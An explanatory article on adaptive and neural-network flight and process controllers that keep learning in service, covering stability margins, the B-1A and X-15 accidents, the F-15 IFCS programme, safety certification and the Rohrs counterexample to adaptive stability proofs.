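# Neural network controllers that keep learning in service: transients, changes of operating regime and validation

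## What a controller that learns in service is and why it is wanted

A neural network controller is an automatic control system in which an artificial neural network computes some or all of the commands to a machine. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers normally set the weights by training, in which a program feeds the network recorded examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. In most applications the weights stay fixed after training. Some controllers, however, keep changing their weights while they fly an aircraft or run a factory, which is called learning in service, online learning or online adaptation.

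The idea of a controller that learns in service is older than its use with neural networks and comes from adaptive control. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes adaptive control as the automatic adjustment of a controller in real time when the characteristics of the machine are unknown or change. The book dates significant progress in the field to the early 1970s, and its worked examples include a furnace for drying phosphate. Such a controller is wanted because it may cope with damage, wear and conditions that its designers never considered, but after some time in service it differs from the controller that was tested.

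### The feedback loop in a shower

A shower with an electronic mixer valve illustrates most of the vocabulary. A sensor in the shower head measures the water temperature, a small computer compares it with the 38 °C the user set, and a motor turns the valve. The computer is the controller, and the valve, pipes and heater together are the plant, the thing being controlled. The error is the difference between the wanted and measured temperatures, and the feedback loop is the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting.

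How strongly the controller responds to a given error is its gain. Suppose the controller acts once every few seconds, which is long enough for the effect of the last turn to reach the sensor, and turns the valve by K units for each degree of error. Suppose too that each unit of turn shifts the water by b degrees. Then one step later the error is

new error = (1 − bK) × old error

and everything depends on the product bK. At 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. At 1.5 the errors run 8, −4, 2, −1, so the water overshoots every time but the swings die out. At exactly 2 they run 8, −8, 8, −8 for ever. Above 2 each swing is larger than the last until the valve hits its end stops, and from then on the water alternates between scalding and cold. An oscillation of this kind, which sustains itself at a fixed size, is a limit cycle.

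The transient is the period between a disturbance and the return to steady operation. A control loop can eventually settle well and still cause harm during the transient, as when a shower burns someone before it returns to the right temperature.

The stability margin is the amount of extra gain or delay that the loop can take before its oscillations stop dying out. With bK at 0.5, the gain could rise fourfold before bK reaches its limit of 2, a margin of about 12 decibels. Delay reduces this margin. If a longer pipe makes every reading one step old, the limit on bK falls to 1 and the gain can only double, even though the controller has not changed.

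Plants also change. When somebody opens the kitchen tap, the pressure drops and a unit of valve turn shifts the temperature further than before, so b has gone up. An operating regime is a range of conditions in which the plant behaves in roughly the same way. *Application of an artificial neural network to on-line control of a process* (Williams, Evans and colleagues, 1993) describes a laboratory example only slightly more complicated than a shower. It has two tanks, each 1.2 metres high, with a pump and a valve to regulate the water level. The outflow from such tanks does not rise in proportion to the level, so an engineer who tunes a simple controller around one level may have to retune it for another.

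Another important term for learning is the reference model, the ideal response that the controller tries to make the plant follow. It specifies how to reach 38 degrees, for instance by a smooth rise over ten seconds with no overshoot. The error at each moment is the distance from that curve, so a poor transient shows up as error even if the final temperature is right. In aircraft, the reference model describes how the machine should respond to the pilot's stick. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes the reference model for nose-up and nose-down motion on NASA's experimental F-15 as having a chosen frequency and damping, much like a weight on a well-damped spring.

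### Four ways to cope with a plant that changes

The most conservative option is a robust fixed controller, whose single setting works acceptably across all the expected variation. If b in the shower ranges from 1 to 4, then K = 0.4 keeps the product bK between 0.4 and 1.6, and the loop is stable throughout. It responds slowly when b is near 1 and oscillates before settling when b is near 4. The designer has to know the bounds on b in advance. If b reached 5, bK would be 2 and the oscillations would no longer die out. Flight controllers behave similarly. Bosworth notes that they tolerate a fairly wide range of changes in the aircraft, but that stability and controllability degrade as the changes become more extreme.

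Gain scheduling replaces the single setting with a table. The designer works out a good setting for each condition beforehand, and the controller looks up the one that matches the current condition. Aircraft controllers usually look up settings by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to that of sound). A shower could look up K from the reading of a flow meter. This can perform much better than one compromise setting, and the lookup is immediate because nothing has to be learned. But it requires more knowledge in advance. Someone has to identify which conditions matter, fit a sensor for each and find settings for the whole table. If limescale builds up in the valve and the table doesn't cover it, the controller keeps using the settings for a clean valve.

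In offline retraining, the controller learns between periods of use. Engineers collect data from the machine in operation, retrain or retune the controller, test the new version and install it. They do not need to foresee every change, but a change must be slow enough to be handled at the next update, and the data must include enough of the new condition to learn from. Offline retraining therefore suits gradual changes such as limescale build-up, but it cannot help a pilot who loses part of a tail surface in mid-flight.

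The great advantage of learning in service is that it requires the least knowledge of what will change. The designer still needs to know enough to choose a reference model that the plant can follow, perhaps even when damaged, and to choose which measurements the network receives and how fast it learns. Learning rules also rely on less obvious assumptions. Most rules for the shower, for example, would assume that turning the valve in a particular direction makes the water hotter. If a plumber swapped the pipes, b would be negative, and every positive value of K would make the error grow.

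In practice engineers mix these approaches. Landau and colleagues observe that designers have often neglected robustness in the fixed designs underneath adaptive controllers, and they think this must be corrected before any adaptation is added. The F-15 broadly followed this pattern, with a conventional controller for ordinary flying and a neural network for errors too large for that controller to handle.

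### Direct and indirect adaptation

An adaptive controller can use data to adjust either its own parameters or a model of the plant from which it computes those parameters.

Direct adaptation changes the controller straight from the error. In the shower, if the water lags behind the reference model, K goes up; if it overshoots, K comes down. Nobody estimates b. The formula that turns errors into changes is the learning rule, and a common form for a single weight is

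change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error) × (input to that weight)

with the sign depending on how the designer defines the error. The learning rate, or adaptation gain, sets how far the weight moves for a given error. The rule on the F-15 had this core, plus a term to damp the weights.

This creates a second feedback loop around the first. The inner loop moves the valve, and the outer loop adjusts K and has its own gain and transients. If the learning rate is too low, K reaches a good value long after the user has left the shower, and if it is too high, K overshoots. Designers commonly add a dead zone, which switches off learning when the error is below a certain size so that sensor noise does not make K drift, and a weight limit, which sets a hard bound on how far a weight may move.

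In a direct scheme, the neural network usually sits beside the conventional controller and adds a correction to its commands. The F-15's network for pitch (nose-up and nose-down motion) was in effect a weighted sum of seven inputs. Bosworth explains that three of the weights amounted to adjustments of gains that the fixed controller already had, while another added a feedback path from the angle at which the wing meets the air. Learning in this case meant retuning a few gains and adding a few connections. A NASA summary of the same system explains that it is called "direct" because the controller reduces the error without regard to its cause and without estimating the aircraft's characteristics.

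Indirect adaptation estimates a model and uses it to set the controller. If the shower's computer turns the valve by 2 units and the water warms by 6 degrees, it estimates that b is about 3 and sets K to 0.5/3, or roughly 0.17, which brings the product bK back to 0.5. If b changes, the computer updates its estimate and recalculates K.

The natural place for a neural network here is inside the model. Williams and colleagues trained a network to predict the level in their tanks. Every 36 seconds the controller searched for the valve signal predicted to bring the level closest to the target, with a penalty on large valve movements. The network was trained beforehand and did not learn in service. If it kept training while the pump ran, the scheme would become indirect adaptation.

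NASA planned the step in just this way for the F-15. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a fact sheet on the project, the first generation of the system began with a network that engineers trained on wind-tunnel data and left fixed in flight. A separate algorithm estimated how the aircraft was actually responding. A second network learned the differences between the two, and the control algorithm worked from the corrected picture. The second generation dropped the identification step and let a network act on the feedback errors, which NASA expected to give a quicker response to failures. (The fact sheet is loose with its labels and calls the first generation "direct", so the descriptions are a better guide than the names.)

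The two schemes fail in different ways. Indirect adaptation depends on the accuracy of its model. If the shower's computer estimates b at 0.6 when the true value is 3, it will set K to about 0.83. The product of K and the true b is then 2.5, which makes a harmless loop unstable even though every step after the estimate was correct. A good estimate can also be hard to get, because the valve hardly moves while the water stays at 38 degrees, and the data then contain almost no information about b.

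Research on the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, faces both problems. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) treats it as well known that the indirect version can be unstable unless the estimates converge to the true values, so such methods deliberately add a small exploratory signal to the control input. Existing methods also need either a controller that already stabilises the plant or a very accurate first estimate, and a damaged aircraft may have neither. The paper uses direct adaptation to avoid this requirement.

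Direct adaptation has its own weakness, because it responds only to the error. The shower's rule doesn't measure the stability margin, so a higher K may bring the water closer to the reference model while using up the margin. This conflict appeared in the F-15 flights.

### Damage, wear and the B-1A

The argument for accepting these risks is that designers cannot foresee every change in a plant. A fixed controller or a table of settings relies on assumptions about the plant, and a serious failure invalidates them. NASA wrote in its fact sheet that the predefined control system is "virtually worthless" after a major failure of a control surface. Normal operation also changes a plant, though less severely. Valves scale up, and an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Engineers can schedule settings for fuel because they know about the change and can measure it. The case for learning is strongest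 for changes that are large, sudden and unforeseen.

Bosworth opens with the crash of a B-1A in California in August 1984. The B-1A was a prototype bomber whose wings could swing forward for slow flight and back for fast flight. Swinging the wings forward moves the lift forward, so fuel has to move between tanks to keep the centre of gravity ahead of it. According to *Escape Capsule*, a page by the X-Hunters, who are aviation enthusiasts, the crew was testing minimum control speed at 6,000 feet and did not transfer the fuel by hand. As the wings came forward, the centre of gravity passed its limit, and the bomber stalled too low to recover. The crash killed one man and injured two, according to the Los Angeles Times article *B-1 Bomber ‘Ingests’ Birds, Crashes*.

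In terms of the shower example, b changed within moments to a value outside the range for which K was chosen. Bosworth writes that the change in stability exceeded the robustness of the control system, and that an adaptive system could potentially adjust to such a change and keep the aircraft flyable.

The accident shows the need for an adaptive controller more clearly than it shows that one would have worked. The controller would have had to find new settings in the short time between the loss of stability and the stall, near the lowest speed at which the aircraft was controllable, where the control surfaces produce little force whatever the command. There were also simpler defences. Check-Six, another enthusiasts' site, reports from the investigation that a centre-of-gravity warning light and two master warning lights worked on the day, although the two survivors did not recall seeing them.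 An interlock that stopped the wings from moving until the fuel had moved would probably have prevented this crash. But somebody has to anticipate each failure to build an interlock for it. A controller that learned quickly and safely enough would cover some of the failures for which nobody had built one.

### Approval rests on tests of one function

Safety is the difficult part. When engineers approve a conventional controller, their evidence concerns one fixed function from measurements to commands. They can run it through many test cases, calculate its stability margins and argue that it will behave in service as it did on the bench, because the function is the same. That argument fails if the controller learns in service, because learning changes the function. If the shower controller was tested with K at 0.17 and a month of use has raised K to 0.5, the test results no longer apply to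 it. With b still at 3, the product bK has risen from about 0.5 to 1.5, which removes most of the stability margin.

There are also too many possible controllers to test them all. If the permitted range of each of the F-15's seven pitch weights is divided into ten steps, that axis alone has ten million combinations. The combination the aircraft ends up with depends on the manoeuvres it has flown. The standard measurements apply only to a fixed function, so to calculate stability margins from the flights with adaptation, Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant at their average values. Many adaptive control loops, not only those with neural networks, present the same difficulty in verifying stability and consistent behaviour, as Sorin, Broussard and Roblin (2001) point out in *Industrial process control using neural networks*.

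In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplace safety, published a review by P. Lisboa of the industrial use of neural networks in safety-related applications. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, by Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York, draws on it as an extensive survey of a field in which medicine, industrial process control and defence all had uses for networks. The paper reports that these networks stayed in advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. An advisory network may suggest a diagnosis or a valve setting, but a person or another system makes the decision. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) describes the same restriction, and adds that networks are attractive because they can operate in unpredictable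 and changing environments.

This is the York group's account of safety-critical work. Networks did run control loops elsewhere, as in the laboratory tanks of 1993. Where lives were at stake, the ability to adapt was a reason to want a network, but it also gave the people who had to approve it more to worry about.

Kurd and Kelly mention an obvious compromise: permit learning during development and forbid it after deployment. The safety argument then stays valid because the function stays fixed. As the B-1A illustrates, however, a network with frozen weights cannot retune itself after a change that its training did not cover, though it may be a better fixed controller than its predecessors.

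A later HSE study, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), gathered 247 uses of artificial intelligence from HSE staff and from an anonymous survey run mainly on LinkedIn, so the proportions are indicative at best. It classed 21.0% as control of plant or equipment, a broad category that includes warehouse robots and quarry vehicles as well as industrial processes. In some workplaces, then, AI clearly does more than give advice. The safeguards that respondents described included human approval of high-risk decisions, parallel safety systems without any AI, and thorough testing before deployment. The classification scheme records how mature each system is and whether it runs in real time, but not whether it keeps learning in service.

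## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its self-adjusting gain

On 15 November 1967, almost seventeen years before the B-1A accident, the third X-15 broke up over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. The aircraft, a rocket-powered research aeroplane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, had an adaptive controller. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

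The controller was the MH-96, built by Minneapolis Honeywell. It used electronic circuits and motors, not a neural network, to adjust one gain for each axis of rotation: pitch, roll and yaw (nose left or right). Even with only three gains to adjust, the system could let them drift far from the values the aircraft needed, with no warning to the pilot.

### A gain held at the edge of oscillation

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet and Mach 0.8, and its rocket carried it as high as 354,200 feet. A tail surface produces force in proportion to dynamic pressure, the pressure that moving air exerts on whatever it strikes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), dynamic pressure in these flights ranged from 1,889 pounds per square foot to practically zero. In terms of the shower example, b fell almost to zero at the top of the climb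 and rose again quickly during the descent, so a gain low enough for thick air would have very little effect in thin air.

A gain schedule would have needed reliable air data, but the X-15 used its pressure-based airspeed and altitude readings only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet. The MH-96 did not need such data because it found the highest usable gain by trial.

When the pilot moved the stick, a simple reference model, built as a circuit, converted the movement into a desired rate of rotation. In this model, the pitch rate made about 63% of the change to its new value in half a second. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate. The controller multiplied the difference between the two rates by the gain and sent the result to a servo, which moved the tail through hydraulic actuators.

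The gain changer worked on top of this loop. If the gain is high enough, the servo and actuators begin to oscillate at a frequency of their own, and engineers call the gain at which this starts the critical gain. A filter picked out oscillations near that frequency and a rectifier converted them into a steady voltage proportional to their size. The circuit then subtracted a fixed reference voltage. In symbols,

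y = |filtered controller output| − reference

Motors raised the gain when y was negative, meaning the oscillation was smaller than the reference, and lowered it when y was positive. In steady flight the gain therefore stayed near the level at which a faint tremor just persisted. As the air thinned, each movement of the tail had less effect, so the tremor faded and the gain rose. The reverse happened as the air thickened. The product of the gain and the tail's effectiveness stayed roughly constant, so the aircraft responded to the stick in much the same way at any height where the tail still worked.

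Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 paper from NASA's Flight Research Center, that the design sacrificed stability by deliberately running the servo loop with almost no gain margin. In the shower example, this would be like the computer always keeping bK just below 2.

The method also relied on the tremor accurately indicating the stability margin, but other signals could interfere. Turbulence, structural vibration, stick movements and electrical noise all contain some energy at the filter's frequency. The circuit responded to this energy as it would to a real oscillation and lowered the gain needlessly. In the atmosphere this did little harm, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

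The other, more dangerous error could occur when a large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limits, because an amplifier at its limit cannot reproduce a small tremor on top of that signal. The filter then received no tremor, so the motors raised the gain as if the loop were quiet. Once the gain passed its critical value, the servo loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed, then continued as a limit cycle.

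### The record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew in December 1961 and did well by most measures. NASA counts two persistent failures in 65 flights, each confined to one axis, and the pilot noticed only one of them. When engineers varied the aerodynamics of a simulated X-15 until it was unflyable without assistance, the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. On the real aircraft, a coating of experimental heat-shield material made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other, but this did not affect how the aircraft flew.

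Pilots valued the adaptive controller most on re-entry. Its gain was already high in thin air, so it damped out most of the swinging before the deceleration built up. The fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s usually did not, and a pilot who tried to stop the swinging by hand could make it worse. In thicker air, pilots rated the two types about the same. The gain changer was there to keep the aircraft's response constant, but pilots hardly noticed this because a pilot moves the stick until the aircraft does what he wants. Thompson and Welsh point out that fixed-gain dampers had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and question whether operational aircraft needed an adaptive system.

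Before the crash, engineers using a ground simulator had already found that a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain enough to switch off the small rockets that steered the aircraft in near vacuum. They added a filter that removed most of the effect of large, slow stick inputs. The filter still had to pass the small, rapid signals that the gain changer depended on, so electrical noise could also get through.

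On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the one NASA describes in detail, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch and some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, and the tail surfaces moved at their maximum speed in response. The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces for both pitch and roll, moving them together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. Pitch control used all the available movement and left none for roll.

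### The flight of 15 November 1967

Adams was to climb to 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA analysis by Barshi, Statler and Orr, based on the accident board's report.

The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip pod began to arc, spreading electrical noise through the aircraft until 10:33:53. Within about 20 seconds of the start of the arcing, warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments came on, and Adams reported them. At 10:31:34 he switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally.

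Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings for one of the experiments and banked further than planned. The nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged, but he had them working again within about five seconds.

Meanwhile the noise repeatedly pushed the gains down. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched on the steering rockets when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and switched them off when it fell below 60%. The rockets were therefore off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, which Adams could not see. By chance, they had just come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded and nothing seemed wrong.

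The X-15 reached its peak altitude at about 10:32:51. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* gives the height as 266,000 feet and the top speed as Mach 5.2. Ten seconds later the ground controller told Adams that his heading was going in the right direction. At 10:33:05 Adams changed to the left-hand stick, which fired the steering rockets directly. He apparently misread the attitude instrument and turned the nose still further from the flight path. The aircraft was flying sideways as it descended through 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin near Mach 5. Adams radioed at 10:33:39 that the controls seemed "squirrelly" and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin.

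Adams held the controls against the spin for most of its duration. The MH-96 switched the automatic steering rockets back on, and they fired almost continuously in the same direction. But a circuit designed to detect a failed gyroscope treated the high yaw rate as a fault and shut off the yaw damper, again with no indication to the pilot. At about 120,000 feet, some combination of control and the aircraft's natural stability stopped the rotation. By 10:34:30 the X-15 was upside down in a 45-degree dive at about Mach 4.7.

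Seven seconds later the tail began to swing up and down through 20 degrees, reversing roughly every three-quarters of a second. It was moving at 26 degrees per second, the fastest it could go. The aircraft broke up at 10:34:54, at about 60,000 feet.

### Why the gain did not come down

In an ordinary re-entry, the thickening air would have made the tremor grow, and the gain changer would have reduced the gain. This reduction was often late because slack in the mechanical linkages kept small servo movements from reaching the tail. The gain could stay at its maximum until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack.

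In the spin, the large stick commands and fast rotation saturated the electronics and hid the tremor, and all the gains rose to their maximum. When the aircraft came out of the spin into rapidly thickening air, the pitch gain was far too high and the servo loop became unstable. Thompson and Welsh conclude that commands from either the pilot or the controller itself kept blocking the gain reduction. The tail was already moving as fast as it could, so Adams had no effective pitch or roll control, and the MH-96 could not damp the motion either. He could have lowered the gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was the problem, and he was being thrown about under high acceleration.

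Noise from the electrical disturbance made the gain too low on the way up, and saturation made it too high during the final oscillation on the way down. Making the gain changer more or less sensitive would have reduced one error but risked worsening the other.

The adaptive controller's share of the blame varies across the flight. The arcing probe started the trouble, and Barshi and colleagues fault management for not requiring environmental tests of experimental equipment before it went on the aircraft. The MH-96 made the probe's electrical noise dangerous by tying the steering rockets to the gain. The heading error involved a confusing display, a heavy workload and a ground team that kept reassuring the pilot. The control room had no heading indicator, and the board recommended one, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The board also recommended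 screening pilots for vertigo, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

The case against the MH-96 is strongest for what happened after the spin, because Adams had recovered from it with some altitude left. Barshi and colleagues believe that he would probably have avoided the oscillation if he had disengaged the controller when he changed sticks, as procedure required. Thompson and Welsh note that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would also have prevented the oscillation. They do not blame the accident solely on the adaptive concept, but they do not excuse it either, because an adaptive system was supposed to cope with such practical compromises. A moderate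 fixed gain would probably not have set off this oscillation.

### A later controller in a simulated X-15

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* how the MH-96 might have contributed to the crash and what a modern adaptive controller would have done. They had described a simulation two years earlier in a conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*.

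The simulation combined a model of the X-15's motion in all directions with a reconstruction of the MH-96. An automatic controller stood in for the pilot and flew a typical high-altitude mission. Eighty seconds into the run, the researchers cut the right tail surface's effectiveness by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the peak and fell into a spin, and the gain began to cycle.

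They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller built on a conventional linear-quadratic regulator, with settings for ten points along the planned flight. Adaptive parameters added a correction to the regulator's commands. The learning rule was the usual one, with two safeguards. The first subtracted the part of the error caused by the tail reaching its position limit, since changing the parameters could not remove that part. The second pulled the parameters back if they grew beyond a set bound. With the same damage, the new controller completed the mission almost as well as an undamaged aircraft, although the tail spent long periods at or near its limits.

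The 2008 paper concludes from this that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

The simulated failure disabled most of one tail surface, whereas the real disturbance lowered the gains and switched off the steering rockets, which are not among the simulation's control inputs. The simulation also did not include a pilot who could misread an instrument.

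The simulation also ended differently from the real flight. Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, so they could not test the new controller in the dive where the real oscillation began. Their model limits how far the tail can move, but the paper describes no limit on how fast it can move, and the limit on the real tail's speed sustained the oscillation in 1967.

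The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96 and had settings prepared for that particular mission. The 2008 paper does not show the regulator flying the damaged aircraft with adaptation switched off, so it is unclear how much the learning rule contributed. The simulation is good evidence that the later design can handle a sudden, lopsided loss of control that a reconstructed MH-96 cannot, but it does not establish whether the new controller would have saved Adams.

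## How a learning rule with a stability proof can fail

The MH-96 found its gains by trial. Theorists later derived learning rules with proofs that the loop would settle, and by the end of the 1970s these proofs covered broad classes of plants. The proofs are sound, but they assume that the designer knows the plant's structure exactly, which is never true of a physical machine. A plant with a single learned gain is enough to show what can go wrong.

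### One gain and its proof

Suppose that a quantity x should stay at zero, but grows if left alone, as the lean of an upright pole does. Its rate of change, written x′, is

x′ = ax + u

where a is a positive constant that nobody knows and u is the control. The controller pushes back in proportion to x, with u = −kx, so x′ = (a − k)x. If k is greater than a, x shrinks to zero. Otherwise it doesn't. The controller learns k by the rule

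k′ = g·x²

where g is the learning rate. The gain rises while there is any error, rises faster when the error is large, and never falls.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Choose any number K greater than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − K)²/(2g)

V can never be negative. As time passes, its first term changes at the rate x·x′ = (a − k)x² and its second at the rate (k − K)x². In the sum, k cancels and leaves

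V′ = −(K − a)x²

which is never positive. V therefore never rises, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite, and x must die away. The controller does not need to know a or K. The proof only needs some K to exist.

This works for every positive learning rate and every starting point, but it proves less about k than about x, because the gain k stays finite but may settle at any value above a. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, complain that many papers claim "global asymptotic stability" when they have shown only that the plant's output converges and the learned parameters stay bounded.

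The proof also leaves open how large x becomes on the way. For this plant there is an exact answer. Setting K equal to a makes V′ zero, so x² + (k − a)²/g keeps its starting value. With a = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0, that value is 1 + 1/g. The peak of x comes when k passes 1, and k stops rising when x reaches zero, so

peak x = √(1 + 1/g)

final k = 1 + √(1 + g)

| Learning rate g | Peak x | Time of the peak | Final gain k |
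|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 3.0 s | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.6 s | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.01 s | 11.05 |
| 400 | 1.001 | 0.002 s | 21.0 |

With slow learning, the error grows tenfold before the controller starts to reduce it. A machine whose safe range ends at 5 would break during this transient, even though the stability proof still holds. Fast learning almost removes the transient but leaves the gain at many times the value the plant needs, which does no harm in the ideal plant.

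### A late and noisy measurement

If each measurement reaches the controller 0.1 seconds late and the gain k is constant, the loop becomes x′(t) = x(t) − k·x(t − 0.1), which is stable only for k between 1 and about 15.1. At the upper limit, the loop has an oscillation that neither grows nor dies out. Its frequency ω must satisfy tan(0.1ω) = ω, which gives ω ≈ 15.04 radians per second, and the gain is then √(1 + ω²).

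At g = 400, the delay-free formula gives a final gain of 21, well beyond the limit. The formula underestimates the gain, because the delay keeps x large for longer and k keeps rising during that time. At g = 100, the formula gives 11.05, which is within the limit, but a step-by-step calculation that includes the delay takes k past 15.1 in under a quarter of a second if the sensor reads zero until the disturbance arrives. The loop then begins to oscillate, which makes the learning rule increase k further, and the rule can't lower it again. At g = 10, the same calculation ends with k near 5, which is safe.

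Noise causes a slower failure, even without a disturbance. Suppose the controller learned its gain of 11.05 at g = 100 before the delay appeared, and x has returned to zero. The sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Positive and negative readings cancel on average, but their squares average 0.0025, so k rises by at least 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25 per second and passes the limit within about 16 seconds.

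This estimate assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the last, uses the average rise, and applies the limit for constant gains to a slowly changing gain. It also ignores how the noise moves x through the controller, which would only make k rise faster. Lowering the learning rate delays the failure. At g = 10, starting from a gain near 5, the same noise takes six or seven minutes to cause it.

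### The Rohrs counterexample

In his 1982 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Charles Rohrs examined how the published learning rules behave when the plant has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues presented the findings at a conference in 1982 in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* and published a revised journal version in 1985 as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

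The counterexample uses a very ordinary plant. In engineers' notation, where s stands for taking the rate of change, the journal version has

plant = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer knows only about the left-hand factor, a simple lag with a time constant of one second. The unmodelled right-hand factor is well damped and settles about fifteen times faster than the lag, so most engineers would ignore it. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), a lag three times as fast as the plant's.

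The controller computes u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command and y the measured output, and it learns both gains from the error. Without the fast dynamics, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would make the system match the reference model perfectly. With the fast dynamics included, a standard stability calculation shows that a controller with fixed gains remains stable until k_y reaches about −17. The simulations started at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, so a controller fixed at those gains would have been far from instability.

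| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | output settles with an error, gain drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the loop's response lags by half a cycle, so a correction arrives when the error has changed sign and adds to it. The learning rule also behaves like an amplifier at that frequency, with a gain that grows over time. Eventually the oscillation grows uncontrollably, even though the loop would still be stable if k_r and k_y were fixed at their current values.

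At 8 radians per second the lag is smaller and that mechanism does not operate. But the disturbance appears in both the error and the measured output, and the rule multiplies the two. The product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the gains creep in one direction, just as squared noise pushed k upwards in the one-gain example. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues found this creep at every disturbance frequency they tried. Halving the disturbance that remains at the output makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

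The stability proofs had excluded all this by assuming that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which roughly measures how sluggishly the plant responds to very fast inputs. With that knowledge, the designer could keep the lag in the error loop's response to at most a quarter of a cycle at every frequency. Fast unmodelled dynamics, however small, always add lag at high frequencies, so the condition fails in practice.

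The simulations in the conference paper went unstable with disturbances of a few millionths, and the paper concluded that the existing algorithms could not be "considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". Other researchers then found errors in those simulations, and the journal version used disturbances of 0.5 and 3. It also reached a milder conclusion, accepting adaptive algorithms where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" can guarantee stability.

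The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, directly after the paper. He did not dispute that the loops went unstable, but he thought the amplifier argument missed part of the cause. In his account, a constant command does not contain enough information to determine two gains, so the gains can drift. A slow, large enough sine wave would prevent this. His common-sense rule was "don't fit a model to bad data". If the designer cannot choose the command, the controller can monitor how informative its data are and, when they are poor, add a small test signal or stop learning.

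Twenty years later, Anderson (2005) wrote in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that the counterexample had "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". He treats it as one of several failures that theory can now explain and designers can avoid, which seems a fair verdict on the broader claim. The narrower claim, that the rules as published would drift to instability under a persistent disturbance, remains valid, and later designs include some protection against this drift.

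### Drift, bursting and persistent excitation

The constant command in Åström's reply is easy to work through. The plant's steady output is twice its input, so at r = 2 the output settles at exactly 2 whenever

k_r = 0.5 − k_y

The pairs (1.5, −1), (10.5, −10) and (17.5, −17) all satisfy this equation and give zero error while the command stays constant, but the last pair is on the brink of instability. The learning rule depends only on the error, so it does not favor any of these pairs, and a small persistent disturbance can carry the gains along the line of solutions, which engineers call parameter drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe it as a kind of instability that feedback loops with fixed parameters do not have.

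Persistent excitation is the condition that removes this freedom. The inputs must vary enough, in every time window of some fixed length, to identify all the parameters. If w(t) is the list of signals that multiply the learned weights, the condition is that for every direction v of unit length in the space of weights,

the integral of (v·w)² over each window ≥ α

for some fixed positive α. Any error in the weights then shows up in the output within one window. A constant command varies in one direction and can determine one parameter. A sine wave has an amplitude and a phase, and can determine two.

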